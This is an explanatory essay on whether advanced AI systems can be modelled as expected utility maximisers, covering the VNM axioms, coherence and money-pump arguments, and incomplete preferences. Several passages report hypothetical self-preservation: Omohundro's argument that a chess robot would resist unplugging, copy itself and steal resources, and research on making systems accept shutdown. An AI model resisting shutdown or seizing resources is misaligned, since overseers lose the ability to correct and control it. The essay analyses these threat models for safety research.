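# Can advanced AI systems be modelled as expected utility maximisers with a simple utility function?

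## Utility functions, world-states and world-histories

An expected utility maximiser assigns a number to each possible outcome, calculates the average for each available option, weighted by how likely each outcome is under that option, and takes the option with the highest average. Economists have modelled people and firms this way since the 1940s. More recently, writers on AI risk have applied the model to machines much more capable than their designers. Many of their predictions are based on it, such as that these machines would resist shutdown or gather far more resources than their task seems to need. Whether the model suits a very capable AI system depends on which utility function is used and what that function ranks.

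### Outcomes, lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is anything the agent might end up with. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability (a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome). A preference is the agent's ranking of one option above another. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent ranks higher.

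Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Any three rising numbers would record that order. They would leave open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller no longer minds which. Say that happens at three chances in four. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok sits at 3/4, because that is the expected utility of the lottery it matches:

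EU(lottery) = sum of (probability × utility) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The traveller can now use these numbers to make new choices. A lottery with a 70% chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.7, which is less than Bangkok's 3/4, so the traveller should keep Bangkok. At 80%, the traveller should gamble. The scale is arbitrary, so utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would lead to the same choices as 0, 3/4 and 1. Changing the relative spacing, however, can change the choices. Squaring the utilities gives 0, 9/16 and 1, which keeps the cities in the same order but makes the 70% lottery better than Bangkok.

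All this assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility in the first place. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to do without that assumption. They began with four conditions on preferences, now known as the VNM axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or counts them as exactly equal.
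- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, makes no difference to which of the two the agent prefers.

They then proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

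Each axiom has critics. Many people feel that they would not risk death for ten dollars at any odds, which would violate continuity, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. Whether completeness holds depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, since an agent facing two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, in which case an agent may have no judgement about some pairs of options.

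The theorem also covers only lotteries with known probabilities, which are rare in real life. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the approach to unknown probabilities, using a longer list of axioms. If an agent satisfies these axioms, its preferences determine both a utility function and the probabilities that represent its beliefs.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. The economist Maurice Allais devised the classic case in the 1950s. One version uses a hundred numbered tickets and first offers a choice between $2,400 whatever ticket comes up and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people take the sure $2,400. Removing the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets leaves a choice between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many people then choose the $2,500. Independence rules out this switch because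 the two choices differ only in a part that both options share, so no utility function over sums of money fits both answers.

The philosopher John Broome proposed that if it is rational to treat "nothing" differently in the two choices, the outcomes should be described differently too. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 then becomes a separate and worse outcome than simply winning nothing, and the violation disappears. But redescribing outcomes can remove any violation in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, an expected utility theory that allows every redescription becomes vacuous as a standard of rationality.

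The theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. It requires only a finite set of outcomes, which could be holidays, sums of money, states of the world at one moment (world-states), or complete histories of the world (world-histories). For AI systems, most of the argument concerns world-states and world-histories.

### An agent that acts over time

Unlike a holidaymaker who chooses once, an AI system working on a project makes many choices, and the early ones change what it faces later. The survey *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the usual description of this process. At each step the world is in some state, which the agent generally cannot see in full. The agent receives an observation and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the action and chance.

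A world-state is a snapshot of the whole world at one time, including the agent. Decision theorists also use "state" in a different sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a state is anything outside the decision-maker's control that affects the result, such as whether it will rain.

The agent's history at a given step is everything it has observed and done so far. A policy is a rule for what the agent does after every possible history, including the many that never occur. A world-history, which Levine and others also call a "trajectory", is the full sequence of states from the first step to the last. Levine's definition also includes the agent's observations and actions.

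A policy and a model of how the world works together determine a lottery over world-histories. The probability of each world-history is the product of the probabilities of its first state, each observation given the state, each action under the policy, and each next state given the previous state and action. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a lottery, and an expected utility maximiser chooses the policy whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

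The world model in this recipe is the agent's own, and it may be wrong. Levine gives the example of a pizza drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer who saw only the landing could conclude that the drone had a harmless goal and a bad map, or that its map was accurate and its goal was to block the road. Levine points out that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model, and that observation can't show which is correct without further assumptions.

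The goals of two walkers illustrate the difference between ranking states and ranking histories. Anna wants to be on the summit at noon, while Ben wants to climb the mountain on foot. A utility function over final states can capture Anna's goal by assigning 1 to every state in which she is on the summit at noon and 0 to all others. Taking a cable car would satisfy her goal equally well. No such function can capture Ben's goal, because the final state may be the same whether he walked or rode. Muddy boots and a GPS track would be evidence of a climb, but Ben could fake both. His goal needs a utility function over world-histories that include his own actions.

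A utility function over world-histories can represent any preferences over final world-states by giving each history the utility of its last state. A utility function over final states can't represent all preferences over histories unless the last state holds a complete and reliable record of what came before. Utility functions over histories can also represent moral rules that seem unrelated to results. If a person refuses to lie whatever the consequences, the description of each outcome can include whether they lied, and the utility function can assign lower utility to outcomes in which they did. Absolute prohibitions are still awkward to represent under risk, since almost any act has some small chance of breaking one.

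### Where the question comes from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought the expected utility theorem into the debate about dangerous AI with a conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). In a talk on the paper, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, unless its designers were very careful, a sufficiently powerful chess robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources.

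Omohundro started by defining an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish some goal. If such a system can rewrite itself, it has reason to look for ways in which it wastes resources by its own standards. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and gain nothing. Omohundro held that once the system has removed every flaw of this kind, it behaves as an expected utility maximiser. He also concluded that "the utility function is critical to have explicitly represented", because future versions of the system will modify themselves too and can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear.

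Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known statement of the general argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argued that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be giving up something it values for nothing in return. Thornley (2023), in a critique titled *There are no coherence theorems*, spells out the argument's next step, which is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not accept such losses, so expected utility maximisation will describe them.

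Yudkowsky was careful about how much this would establish. He imagined Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and has no options in between. His spending is equally consistent with a price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life. Robert may never have thought of a figure, and may find the idea of a price on life repellent. He may just move money around until he can see no way to save anyone else.

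A year later, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied to this line of thought in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018). He accepted that a very capable AI would look to humans like an expected utility maximiser, but argued that this tells us little, because every policy maximises some utility function over histories that include actions. He thought the familiar dangers came from systems that pursue goals or explicitly maximise a reward, and that the theorems do not show that an AI must do either.

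### Three claims in one sentence

Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Shah could all agree that "the AI can be modelled as an expected utility maximiser" and mean quite different things by it. At least three claims hide in the sentence:

(a) Some utility function fits the system's behaviour.

(b) A simple utility function predicts the system's behaviour in new situations.

(c) The system contains an explicitly represented utility function and consults it when it chooses.

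Robert's budget shows that claim (a) can be true without establishing (b) or (c). Claim (a) is true of him because a price of $510,000 per life fits all his past choices, and so does a price of $590,000. But if he is offered a new treatment at $550,000 per life, the lower price implies that he will turn it down and the higher price implies that he will buy it. His past choices don't settle which he will do, so claim (b) remains open. Claim (c) is about how he reasons, and he may not use any such price when he decides.

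The gap between fit and prediction is even wider for a thermostat. In an ordinary house, a utility function that peaks at 20 degrees fits everything the thermostat does. Levine suggests wiring the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Each drop in temperature then switches on more cooling, so the room keeps getting colder, which is the opposite of what we would predict from that function. A different function, such as one that gives a point each time the switch closes in the cold, fits both setups, but it does little more than restate how the thermostat is wired.

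Claim (b) can also hold without claim (c). A soap film on a wire frame settles into a shape that locally minimises its surface area. We can use that one quantity to predict the film's shape on new frames, even though the film contains no representation of area.

Checking claim (c) for an AI system would require looking inside it, and knowing how engineers trained it is not enough. Reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, scores an agent's behaviour with an explicit numerical reward. But this reward is part of the training process, and Levine notes that it often does not become the trained agent's effective utility function.

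If claim (c) is true of a system, claim (b) becomes more plausible. Shah himself expected that an explicitly represented utility function would be relatively simple, and that simple functions would usually produce goal-driven behaviour. This is a judgement about likely systems, and no theorem supports it.

Hardly anyone disputes claim (a), at least if outcomes can be world-histories that include the agent's actions. The dispute is mostly about how to get from (a) to (b) or (c), and the predictions about risk depend on one of those two. For example, Omohundro predicts that a chess robot will fight to keep its power supply, a situation the robot has never encountered. A utility function fitted to the robot's past games supports this prediction only if it still describes the robot when someone tries to unplug it.

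## The argument that agents which avoid sure losses maximise expected utility

The coherence argument tries to derive a utility function from competence alone, without any facts about how engineers built or trained the system. In Thornley's reconstruction it runs like this:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
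3. So we can represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better, judged by the agent's own preferences. The argument therefore assumes nothing about what the agent wants. The claim is that an agent without a utility function will sometimes end up with less of whatever it wants.

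At best, the argument establishes claim (a), that some utility function fits the system's behaviour, because its conclusion is only about how behaviour can be represented. Claim (a) is trivial if outcomes can include the agent's own actions, so the examples below use fixed outcomes, such as snacks, heirlooms and pizzas.

### A pump that runs on pennies

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Suppose it prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots, and starts with an apple and 100 pennies. After three trades it has an apple and 97 pennies. After 33 rounds of three trades, it has an apple and one penny. Refusing every offer would have left it with the apple and all 100 pennies, so trading was a dominated strategy. Philosophers call a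 sequence of offers like this a money pump.

No utility function over snacks fits this agent's preferences. The banana would need a higher number than the apple, the carrot a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the carrot, so the apple would need a higher number than itself. In this case, the same cycle of preferences rules out a utility function and makes the agent lose pennies.

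But the pump works only against circles of strict preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs a stronger form of transitivity that also covers options the agent ranks as equal, and Thornley points out that the best available pumps against agents that violate this condition assume completeness. An agent without such circles can still have no utility function, because it may not rank some pairs of options at all.

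### What the cited theorems assume

Defenders of the argument usually appeal to a family of theorems, which Thornley examined one by one. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, and a similar one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, contain nothing about losses.

Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.6 will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. They spend £1.20 and get back £1, so they lose 20p whether or not it rains. Someone with coherent probabilities avoids this loss, but may still have no preference ranking over outcomes such as different holidays.

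The complete class theorem comes closest to proving this claim. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley concluded that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems that derive expected utility maximisation solely from avoiding dominated strategies. Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions and that an English summary can't list them all. He also gave a short proof that an agent immune to money pumps has no cycles in the trades it will pay to make. The two eventually agreed on the narrower claim that if an agent has complete preferences and avoids dominated strategies, we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Shah thought this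 was close to his 2018 claim that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences. So most of the disagreement is about whether a capable agent would have complete preferences.

### The egg and the album

Completeness rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that can persist when one of them gets slightly better. Indifference, by contrast, disappears with any slight improvement to either option. Someone offered two pots that each hold ten dollar bills won't mind which they get, but if a dollar is added to one pot, they will want that one. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't give them one.

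This test shows that completeness isn't automatic even if we go only by an agent's choices. Suppose an agent takes the egg over the album, later trades the egg for the album, and then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. If we know that it likes dollars, we can tell from these choices that it wasn't indifferent between the egg and the album.

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a separate money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Let A be the egg plus a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but does not rank B against either. It starts with A. Someone offers B in exchange, and the agent may accept because it does not prefer A to B. Someone then offers A-minus for B, and it may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, although it knew both offers in advance and could have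 kept A.

Unlike in the penny pump, the agent could refuse either trade without going against a preference. Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg and the dollar (A) for the album (B) will then refuse A-minus and keep the album. It has lost nothing by its own ranking, because it doesn't rank the album below the egg and the dollar.

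Thornley has a short proof that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between two other options, X and Y. The rule could force the agent to act against a preference only if it forbids X, because X is worse than A, and leaves the agent with Y, which is worse than X. But then Y is also worse than A, so an agent that could see ahead would have kept A.

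The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. An agent that lacks this knowledge or can't reason backwards may still lose out, but Thornley attributes this to ignorance, not to the agent's preferences.

As a side effect of the rule, every option the agent turns down limits what it may choose later. Thornley accepts that after turning down a wide enough range of options, the agent would act as if its preferences were complete. Whether that ever happens depends on which options it is offered.

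### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had already built a stronger pump in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), in which the agent has no permissible way out. His key premise is that a choice's rationality depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. For the agent holding the album, taking the egg can't be irrational by itself, since the agent doesn't prefer the album and can no longer recover the lost dollar. Yet the two trades together are irrational, because they leave the agent with A-minus when it could have had A. Gustafsson holds that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so giving up A must have been irrational. An agent must therefore keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A-minus and B. From this requirement he constructs a pump that forces agents with gaps towards a loss at every step.

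When Thornley published his rule, Gustafsson replied that it was a form of "resolute choice", which he said his own book had already rebutted. Resolute choice means sticking to an earlier plan even when nothing in the present situation favours it. The agent with the album has no reason at that moment to refuse the egg, since A is no longer on offer. Gustafsson added that a wish to avoid money pumps can't be the reason for adopting the rule, because having complete preferences avoids them too.

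Thornley replied that he and Gustafsson were discussing different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction. A system that remembers what it has turned down, and acts on that memory, may be irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but it still doesn't lose the dollar. This seems right for purposes of prediction, but showing that such a system is possible does little to show that anyone will build one. Bales, who is also interested in modelling behaviour, suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds, though he doesn't argue for it.

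### Two people and one pizza

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once argued that a financial market could be impossible to exploit and yet have no utility function, because its preferences were incomplete. He later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that agents with gaps have a reason to fill them. In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

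| | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David share one pizza and get a few random offers to replace it. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping, so together they behave like a single agent with gaps in its preferences. If they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes stop them from trading mushroom for pepperoni by way of anchovy.

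John and David could open the route from mushroom to pepperoni with a contract. John agrees to stop vetoing the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to stop vetoing the move from anchovy to pepperoni. This might leave one of them worse off if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. So they randomise which promises take effect, setting the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes have pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. If that happens one time in ten, each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility.

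Wentworth and Lorell concluded that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, it does better by committing to a more complete ranking. They also listed weaknesses in the argument. John and David consider only the current offer when they trade, yet they plan ahead when they sign the contract, and they need to agree about which offers are likely. A topping's value may also depend on what they can swap it for later. Wentworth and Lorell thought the odd mix of foresight and short-sightedness could still be realistic, for instance if a designer or a training process looks ahead on behalf of an agent that doesn't.

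Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the veto rule. An agent that can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni should simply take the anchovy, and then it needs no contract. An agent that can't see this doesn't know that it is missing anything, so it has no reason to sign one. That leaves the far-sighted designer, and Thornley argued that even a designer can't always help. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, choosing A is a mistake because B would have led to an improved A. In the other, choosing B is a mistake because A would have led to an improved B. If a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a mistake is

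0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. A designer who makes the agent always choose B, or always choose A, changes nothing. If the situations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, always choosing B brings the chance of a mistake down to 0.4, and only foresight can bring it lower.

Wentworth answered that foresight isn't enough either, because an agent can plan ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. When someone offers John and David an anchovy pizza, they don't know whether anyone will offer pepperoni afterwards. Thornley responded by treating the anchovy pizza as a lottery over the outcomes it may lead to. If the agent prefers that lottery to mushroom, it accepts, and if it has no preference, neither choice is dominated.

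Let q be the chance that accepting anchovy leads to pepperoni. With the table's utilities, John's expected utility from accepting is 3q + 1 × (1 − q), which exceeds the 2 he gets from mushroom when q is above one half. David gains from accepting at any q. So a far-sighted pair would accept anchovy if pepperoni is more likely than not to follow, but would still disagree if it is less likely.

In the same discussion, Thornley conceded that an agent that does not rank two options loses nothing, by its own standards, if it later comes to prefer one of them, so it has no reason to keep its preferences incomplete. This matters more for real systems, and he regarded it as an unsolved problem for his proposal in *The Shutdown Problem* to train AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they accept being switched off.

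### A formal result on incomplete preferences

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned Thornley's idea into a set of theorems. He asked whether an agent with gaps in its preferences could meet two standards at once. Its preferences must never force it into a sure loss, and it must never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to.

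Petersen's choice rule builds on one from Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley's agent rules out every option that it ranks below another, then any that it ranks exactly equal to one already ruled out, and chooses freely from the rest. Petersen applied this rule to whole plans and added that, when several plans are acceptable now, the agent avoids any that it ranked strictly below another at an earlier stage.

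Petersen proved that an agent following this rule meets both standards, with or without uncertainty about events. The proof doesn't need completeness or even full transitivity, only that no circle of preferences contains a strict preference. The version in which the agent reasons backwards from its last choice also covers cases where the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The memory is necessary there because Bradley's original rule combined with backward reasoning can still leave the agent worse off than it needed to be.

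He then asked whether an agent that keeps applying the rule would gradually fill all its gaps. One of his examples is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Suppose it arbitrarily picks the hay and sets off. We can now predict where it will end up, but it hasn't formed a preference for hay. Petersen also considered agents that don't know what choices lie ahead. If no new options turn up, such an agent fills none of its gaps. If new ones turn up, there is a fixed limit on how many gaps it fills, and some remain no matter how many choices it makes.

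A commenter on Petersen's post objected that an agent following the rule simply completes all its preferences at the start, when it picks its plan. This doesn't affect the proof that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and never suffer a sure loss. But it matters for predicting an agent from the outside, because after its first step the mule behaves like one that simply prefers hay. To tell the two apart, we would have to watch the mule choose many times or add a handful of oats to one side.

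Gaps in an agent's preferences also make it less clear what counts as a dominated choice under risk. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box offers an even chance of the egg plus a dollar or the album plus a dollar, which seems clearly better than the right box's even chance of the egg or the album. But if the egg is in the left box, the choice is between the egg plus a dollar and the album, and if the album is in the left box, the choice is between the album plus a dollar and the egg. The agent has no preference in either case. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires taking the box with the dollar. An agent with gaps can do this, but it needs a further principle.

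### Continuity and Savage's infinite states

Bales points out that nobody has produced a compelling money pump for continuity, just as there is none for completeness. The nearest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and will pay the same to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. Each penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent suffers no sure loss, though its behaviour may look foolish. Bales suggests that an AI system designed to promote wellbeing might behave this way if it assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. The statement that Shah and Thornley agreed on therefore also needs continuity, or a setting that builds it in. This gap is small in practice, because decision theorists have models that drop continuity, and a modeller can also assume continuity as an explicit simplification.

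Thornley had noted that Savage's theorem contains nothing about dominated strategies. Li (2026) raises a different problem in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, which reports an April 2026 proof, worked out with Jingni Yang, that Savage's axioms can make an agent indifferent between an option and a strictly better one.

The simplest case has an endless list of possible states of the world, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Savage's axioms require that the agent can split any event into parts of any relative probability. A single state cannot be split, so each one must have probability zero, even though all of them together have probability 1. Suppose a plain option gives the same prize in every state. An improved option adds a bonus worth 1 unit of utility in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/3 in state 3 and so on, so it is better in every state.

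The first thousand states together have probability zero, so the bonus in those states adds nothing to expected utility. In every other state the bonus is worth less than 1/1000, so it adds less than 1/1000 overall. Replacing a thousand with a larger number makes this bound as small as we like, so the bonus adds exactly zero, and an expected utility maximiser ranks the two options as equal.

The proof is sound for a list of this kind. For larger infinite sets of states, Li's version relies on the axiom of constructibility, an assumption outside standard set theory. The proof is also limited because it yields a tie rather than a money pump and depends on options with infinitely many different payoffs. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, lists several ways to block this kind of construction, such as adding dominance as a separate axiom or using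 the standard rule that probabilities add up across infinite lists.

The coherence argument relies on the claim that agents which don't maximise expected utility risk making dominated choices. Li's result instead concerns agents which do maximise it, and shows that some of them can make dominated choices too. This problem doesn't arise for an AI system with finite memory and finitely many distinguishable outcomes. The result mainly counts against citing Savage's theorem as proof that maximising expected utility protects an agent from dominated choices.

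### Would an advanced AI avoid every sure loss?

Even if only expected utility maximisers could avoid every dominated strategy, someone would still have to show that advanced AI systems will avoid them all. The usual reason to expect this is that developers put enormous effort into making systems capable. They keep only the versions that perform well and use AI to speed up the process. Exploitable behaviour is a form of incompetence, so this effort should remove it. Bales accepts that the effort would make a system less exploitable, but doubts that it would remove every weakness, because the drawbacks of full protection probably outweigh the benefits.

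Company boards, one of his examples, operate under heavy competitive pressure, and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans, from best to worst, Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to put X above Y, Bob and Carol put Y above Z, and Carol and Alice put Z above X. The board then has circular preferences, like the agent with the snacks, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Firms keep using majority votes anyway, presumably because hardly anyone manages to pump them or because voting has other advantages.

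To exploit an AI system through its preferences, someone has to know what those preferences are, want to take advantage of them, and be able to supply the goods. People who own none of a rare mineral can't exploit a system's circular preferences over it. Losses can also happen by accident, when events present the wrong series of choices, but Bales thinks this justifies protection only in situations that are likely to arise. People who want to cheat an AI system also have easier methods, which can work even if its preferences are consistent. They can feed it false information, threaten it, or trade against it with a better understanding of the market.

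Protecting an agent against sure losses also takes effort that developers could put into something more useful, such as teaching the system about finance. When an agent describes the world in fine detail, calculating expected utilities becomes intractable. An agent that only behaves as if it had done the calculation faces the same problem, because its dispositions would amount to a solution. An agent can use cruder descriptions or approximations, but then it gives up some detail or consistency.

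An AI system with circular preferences has a reason to keep them when it designs its own successor, although Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove them. Say the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences has to lack at least one of these. If it prefers A to C instead, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers a change for the worse. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* made the related argument that a short-sighted agent gets what it prefers at every step round the circle, so the pressure to change has to come from outside, for instance from a training process that penalises the losses.

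Much of Bales's case rests on analogy, and the analogy with boards is imperfect. Outsiders seldom decide what a board votes on, but anyone could make offers to an AI system that buys and sells for millions of people, and a trick that worked once would spread. Bales leaves open whether adversaries who obtained a system's code could exploit it in ways that have no human parallel.

He ends with the weaker claim that development will push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations they often meet or where someone is likely to exploit them. This is related to Katja Grace's argument that there is a pressure towards coherence. The weaker claim is much more plausible than the original premise, but it gives less support to predictions about shutdown, because a system may rarely face a real attempt to switch it off and may not be as consistent then as it is in everyday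 trades.

### Agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Shah's essay, thought that he had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. On Kosoy's reading, coherence arguments show that if an agent is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions for the results it expects, then expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical description of it. They don't show that an advanced AI will have goals, which needs a separate argument. Kosoy's argument was that people will want AI systems that can make long-term plans in the physical world, partly as a defence against other, dangerous systems.

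Kosoy didn't think the weaker claim achieves much by itself. It permits any utility function, and the theory of learning agents that Kosoy favours fits the expected utility framework only awkwardly. The dispute over completeness also affects this reading, because an agent can have goals without having a rate at which it would trade one for another. For example, a curator might work hard to preserve both the egg and the album but have no view about which to save from a fire. To model such an agent as an expected utility maximiser, we would have to supply a ranking that the agent doesn't have.

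## Why every policy maximises some utility function over histories

When Shah argued that every policy maximises some utility function, he gave a recipe for writing one down. Take the agent's policy and score each action by whether the policy would have chosen it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Here h is the agent's history up to that step, and the agent's total is the sum of its scores over all steps. An agent that follows the policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step, while an agent that departs from it scores 0 at least once. So the policy maximises U, whatever the policy is. Shah didn't claim to have invented the construction and pointed to an earlier paper that used it.

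### A robot that twitches at random

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches, because its motors are wired to a random number generator. Suppose it twitches left or right at each of ten steps, following a stored random list that begins left, right, right, left. U then gives a point for a left twitch at step one, a point for a right twitch at step two, and so on. The robot scores 10. Any other action at any step would have lost it a point, so by this measure the robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser.

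If the numbers are truly random, the policy has no single action to reward at each step, so we can instead award the point for any twitch that has some chance of happening. The robot still scores 10, but so does a robot that always twitches left. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a similar construction to prove that, for any policy in any environment of the kind used in reinforcement learning, some reward function makes that policy optimal. A policy that never randomises can be the only optimal one, but under this construction a policy that does randomise ties with every policy that avoids the same actions.

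A utility function over histories can make random behaviour optimal, but never strictly better than every alternative. A robot that twitches at random is in effect running a lottery over fixed sequences of twitches. Its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs, so it can't be higher than that of the best sequence.

A commenter on Shah's essay worried that a twitching robot might still be dangerous. A broken robot can't twitch, so the robot might gather power and spare parts to keep itself going. Shah agreed that a very intelligent robot trying to maximise its twitching would be a threat. But a random number generator wired to some motors isn't trying to do that. If it breaks down at step six, the utility function that fits its behaviour gives a point for breaking down at step six.

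"Twitch as much as possible" and Shah's U fit the first five steps equally well. Only the first helps predict what happens when someone approaches with a screwdriver, because the only way to work out U's value in a new situation is to look up what the policy does there. U also takes as much space to write down as the policy itself. Constructing U shows that claim (a), that some utility function fits, is true of everything, but it neither supports nor undermines claim (b), that a simple one predicts new behaviour.

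### When the run can end early

The recipe needs a correction if some actions end the run. Suppose the third twitch on the robot's list tips it off a table and smashes it. By following its policy, the robot scores 3. If it refuses the third twitch, it loses that point but stays on the table, where it can collect a point at each of the seven remaining steps:

2 + 0 + 7 = 9.

So under U, the robot now gets more utility if it departs from the policy to stay intact. A commenter who had co-written the earlier paper fixed this by giving the agent 0 at every later step once it has departed from the policy. Refusing the third twitch then earns 2 points, and falling off the table earns 3. Shah accepted the correction. He had assumed a run that never ends, for which either version works.

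The fix has a small drawback. After one departure from the policy, everything scores 0, so the function no longer favours what the policy would do next over anything else. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) mentions another option, which is to make the reward at each step large enough to outweigh all the later ones. With ten steps, we could award 512 points for obeying the policy at the first step, then 256, 128 and so on down to 1. The third twitch is then worth 128 points, while a robot that stays on the table can earn at most 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127 from the remaining steps, so the robot scores higher by twitching and falling.

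### A round trip at $50 a leg

All these functions rank histories that include the agent's actions. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considered ranking world-states instead. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller could have stayed put at any point.

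Suppose the traveller starts with $200 and ranks states only by city and money. As with the snack trades, the three legs together imply that the traveller prefers being in San Francisco with $50 to being there with $200, which makes no sense for someone who values money.

If the traveller ranks whole histories, including the journeys, the problem disappears because the round trip can have the highest utility. People pay for sightseeing buses that end where they began, and nobody thinks this is irrational. Yudkowsky had used such circular travel as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that he wasn't thinking of preferences over histories. But no coherence theorem requires preferences to be over states, and Ngo thought that some reasonable preferences aren't. An author may want someone to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Like Ben's wish to climb on foot, this is a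 preference about the whole history.

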